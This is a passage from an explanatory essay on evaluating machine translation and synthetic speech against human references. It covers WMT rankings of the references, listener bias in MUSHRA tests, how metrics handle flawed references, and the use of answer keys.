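Two steps give the smallest margin of error, because one step produces nearly unanimous votes and eight leave few votes for each step. Random votes distort the results most when one side should almost always win, which is a reason to prefer three or four steps. Using few steps also limits how much any bias toward newer outputs can build up.

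A ladder built from one family of models may also exaggerate progress. In Bakshi and colleagues' comparison of the two Llama 3 models, the estimated lead is 105 Elo points based on direct votes between the two, but 73 based on their results against other models.

### When translation systems passed their references

As early as GPT-3, readers could no longer tell short human-written texts from machine-written ones. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 online workers to guess whether people or machines had written stories, news articles and recipes. The workers were right 57.9% of the time for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3, compared with 50% for random guessing. They mostly looked at spelling, grammar and style, so the GPT-3 texts could still have contained factual errors that careful readers would have caught.

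Translation has a longer record. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has professionals rate the systems entered in its competition, and they often rate the human reference translation as another entry. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the results of campaigns in which raters marked every error and its severity.

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
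|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

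A human reference translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. Two campaigns had two references each. The references don't seem to have gotten steadily worse. In English–German, the only pair in all three years, the share of reference segments with errors rose and then fell, though different raters and texts could have caused both changes.

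Other WMT results show a less complete reversal. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported human references in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported them there in 6 of 15. For Japanese–Chinese, however, the human reference rose from second place to first.

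Results varied widely between languages in 2025. The English–Icelandic reference scored 87.5 out of 100, about ten points above the best system, while ten systems scored higher than the English–Chinese reference. Several agencies supplied the reference translations, so a reference's rank depends partly on who wrote it. The organizers had also chosen many of the source texts because they were hard for machines, which may have favored the human translators.

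Whether human or AI work ranks first can depend on which qualities raters value. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional translators re-rate English–Russian translations from the 2024 campaign. Two AI systems scored 83.7 and 82.4 for accuracy, ahead of the human reference at 80.8. The human reference scored highest for fluency, at 87.1 compared with 84.1 for the best AI system. If raters gradually gave more weight to accuracy, the reference would fall from first place to third without any change in the translations.

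These translators also spent a median of 6.3 minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds for the original raters, and found about seven times as many errors. That matters because WMT ratings had started to bunch near the top of the scale. According to Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, an article in the translation trade press, raters almost always gave the leading systems of 2024 scores of 90 to 100.

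Hasty rating may have caused part of this bunching. In the original English–Russian ratings, the human reference and six AI systems scored within 4.9 points of each other. When the professional translators rated the same seven, the scores spread over 9.6 points. Slower, better-qualified raters can therefore separate the highest-scoring work more widely without a new reference.

### The top of the scale

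Standard MUSHRA tests of synthetic speech include the human recording twice, once labeled as the reference and once unlabeled among the voices that listeners rate. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2025) tested whether labeling the reference lowers the scores of good synthetic speech. They collected 246,000 ratings from 492 Hindi and Tamil listeners, with different listeners for each version of the test. In one version, they removed the labeled reference but kept the unlabeled copy.

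| Language and best synthetic voice | Labeled reference? | Human recording | Synthetic voice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil, StyleTTS2 | Yes | 85.2 | 71.4 | 13.8 |
| Tamil, StyleTTS2 | No | 78.7 | 76.6 | 2.1 |
| Hindi, VITS | Yes | 84.2 | 67.7 | 16.5 |
| Hindi, VITS | No | 76.4 | 68.8 | 7.6 |

Varadhan and colleagues use the term reference-matching bias for listeners' tendency to mark a voice down for differing from the human recording, even if the difference isn't a fault. Blind comparisons support this. When 15 Tamil listeners didn't know which sample was which, they slightly preferred StyleTTS2 to the human recording, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to 3.

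But removing the label also lowered the human recording's score. In Tamil, the synthetic voice gained 5 points and the recording lost 7. In Hindi, the synthetic voice gained only 1 point and the recording lost 8. Much of the original gap may therefore have arisen because listeners scored the recording higher when they knew it was the reference.

A result from the Hindi test is weaker evidence for matching. A degraded copy of the human recording scored 70.8, more than any of the three synthetic voices, and Varadhan and colleagues suggest that listeners rewarded it for resembling the reference. But it also beat all three, with a score of 71.8, when the reference wasn't labeled, so listeners may have just liked the natural rhythm of human speech.

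MUSHRA's rule for excluding listeners who mark down the hidden human recording also assumes that this recording is best. If a synthetic voice is just as good, the rule can exclude listeners who judge both fairly. In the Hindi data, stricter cutoffs raised the human recording's average score and lowered the synthetic voices' averages, although the ranking didn't change.

### Written criteria

A test can also define the top of the scale in words. Varadhan and colleagues gave 20 listeners in each language a scoresheet on which they counted faults, such as mispronunciations, unnatural pauses and skipped words, and rated the voice's liveliness, quality and rhythm. A formula then combined these answers into a single score.

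With the scoresheet, the spread of scores for the same system fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. The gap between two Tamil voices, StyleTTS2 and FastSpeech2, stayed at about 6.4 points, so the difference between them became easier to detect, and the narrower spread wasn't simply due to higher scores having less room to vary. But the scoresheet also raised the score of a deliberately bad Tamil voice from 20 to 45, so here too a change of format could be mistaken for progress.

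With written criteria, a synthetic voice can score higher than the human recording by having fewer faults. But scores can still get close to the top of the scale. When Varadhan and colleagues combined the scoresheet with an unlabeled reference, the Tamil human recording scored 96.0 and StyleTTS2 scored 91.1. Once most outputs have none of the listed faults, the developer needs a longer list to tell them apart. Scores can also drift, because listeners count more faults when they pay closer attention, and they still rate liveliness by their own standards.

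### When automatic metrics use a flawed reference

Developers also use references in automatic metrics, which score a translation partly by its similarity to a human one. These metrics can rank systems or supply a training reward, but an error in the reference can lower a correct translation's score. Kim and colleagues tested how well metrics handle such errors by damaging the references for 705 passages in each of three language pairs. They used seven kinds of damage, such as adding typos or reversing the meaning, and scored the same translations against the clean and damaged references. A reliable metric should give a higher score when the reference is clean.

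The metrics handled most kinds of damage to the reference well but were less reliable when names were changed. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 to replace names in the reference, the two best metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, gave higher scores with the altered reference than with the original in 27% and 23% of passages. An older metric, chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, did so in 98%. The false names also reversed the order of one to three of the 36 pairs of translation systems under the two best metrics, and six to eight under chrF.

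The chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, which is odd because a wrong name should reduce a reference's overlap with a correct translation. GPT-5.5 may have reworded the rest of each sentence in a way that resembled machine translation. If so, the test partly measured how metrics respond to machine-like wording.

Natural errors are harder to study. Kim and colleagues also used 2024 data with two human translations of each English passage into German, and scored error-free passages from one translation using the other as the reference. The chrF score averaged 59.9 when the reference was also error-free and 52.2 when it had errors. But a metric that uses no references also gave lower scores in the second group, so those passages were probably harder to translate or to score.

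### References made from model outputs

If models write better than the people a lab can hire, experts can edit model outputs instead of writing from scratch. The edited version can combine the model's strengths with the expert's corrections. But it also keeps much of the model's wording, which can favor that model in any test that measures similarity to the reference. Editors can also miss errors in fluent text.

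WMT has moved in this direction. It told participants in its 2026 task on predicting quality scores to expect references that people had made by editing machine translations or that software had selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026).

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) made references of the second kind in *In the Blind*. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and automatic metrics helped choose one translation of each. For 1,363 passages, the researchers also had a fresh human translation. They ranked 30 systems by their chrF scores against each set of references, then compared these rankings with those from human raters. Agreement with the raters' rankings was 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human ones, where 1 means identical rankings.

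That is a good result for a cheap replacement, but it covers only one metric, and the method favored GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of the references. Across the full test, GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score of any system, but human raters ranked it eighth. A lab that built references from its own model's outputs could give that model a similar advantage.

The machine-made references also varied in quality. For about 145 documents, an early version of the selection method chose a translation in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. The researchers fixed this by adding a language check. Human raters later scored the final selections from leading general-purpose models within 2 points of the strongest systems, while selections from specialized open translation models scored 14 to 17 points lower.

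### What references are still good for

A reference can be useful without being the best possible answer. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that three simple reference-based metrics, including chrF, scored individual translated passages better than AI judges and newer trained metrics did, even though human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs that year. AI judges were better at ranking whole translation systems, and Lavie and colleagues say the simple metrics' success was surprising and needs more analysis.

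Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which good references improved agreement among human raters, especially those who lacked expertise or knew only one of the two languages. Poor references made raters more biased and less consistent.

A reference is particularly useful when its author had better information than the rater. In WMT's 2025 tests on Czech speech, translation systems received the videos with automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. For the references, people first corrected the transcripts by watching the videos. If the automatic transcript had a speaker's name wrong, the reference could still have it right, while a rater who saw only the transcript might not notice the mistake.

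Raters who have a list of the correct names, dates and figures can check each one instead of relying on their attention to catch errors. This kind of help becomes more valuable as errors become rare and raters grow more likely to miss them.

A lab could therefore turn its references into answer keys. An expert would list the facts a good answer must get right, and a second person would check them, since 19% to 87% of the reference segments in Kim and colleagues' table contained an error. Raters would see the list but not the full human answer, so they would have less reason to mark an output down for using different words. They could also prefer an answer better written than the expert's. For qualities an answer key can't cover, such as fluency, the lab would still need comparisons with earlier models.
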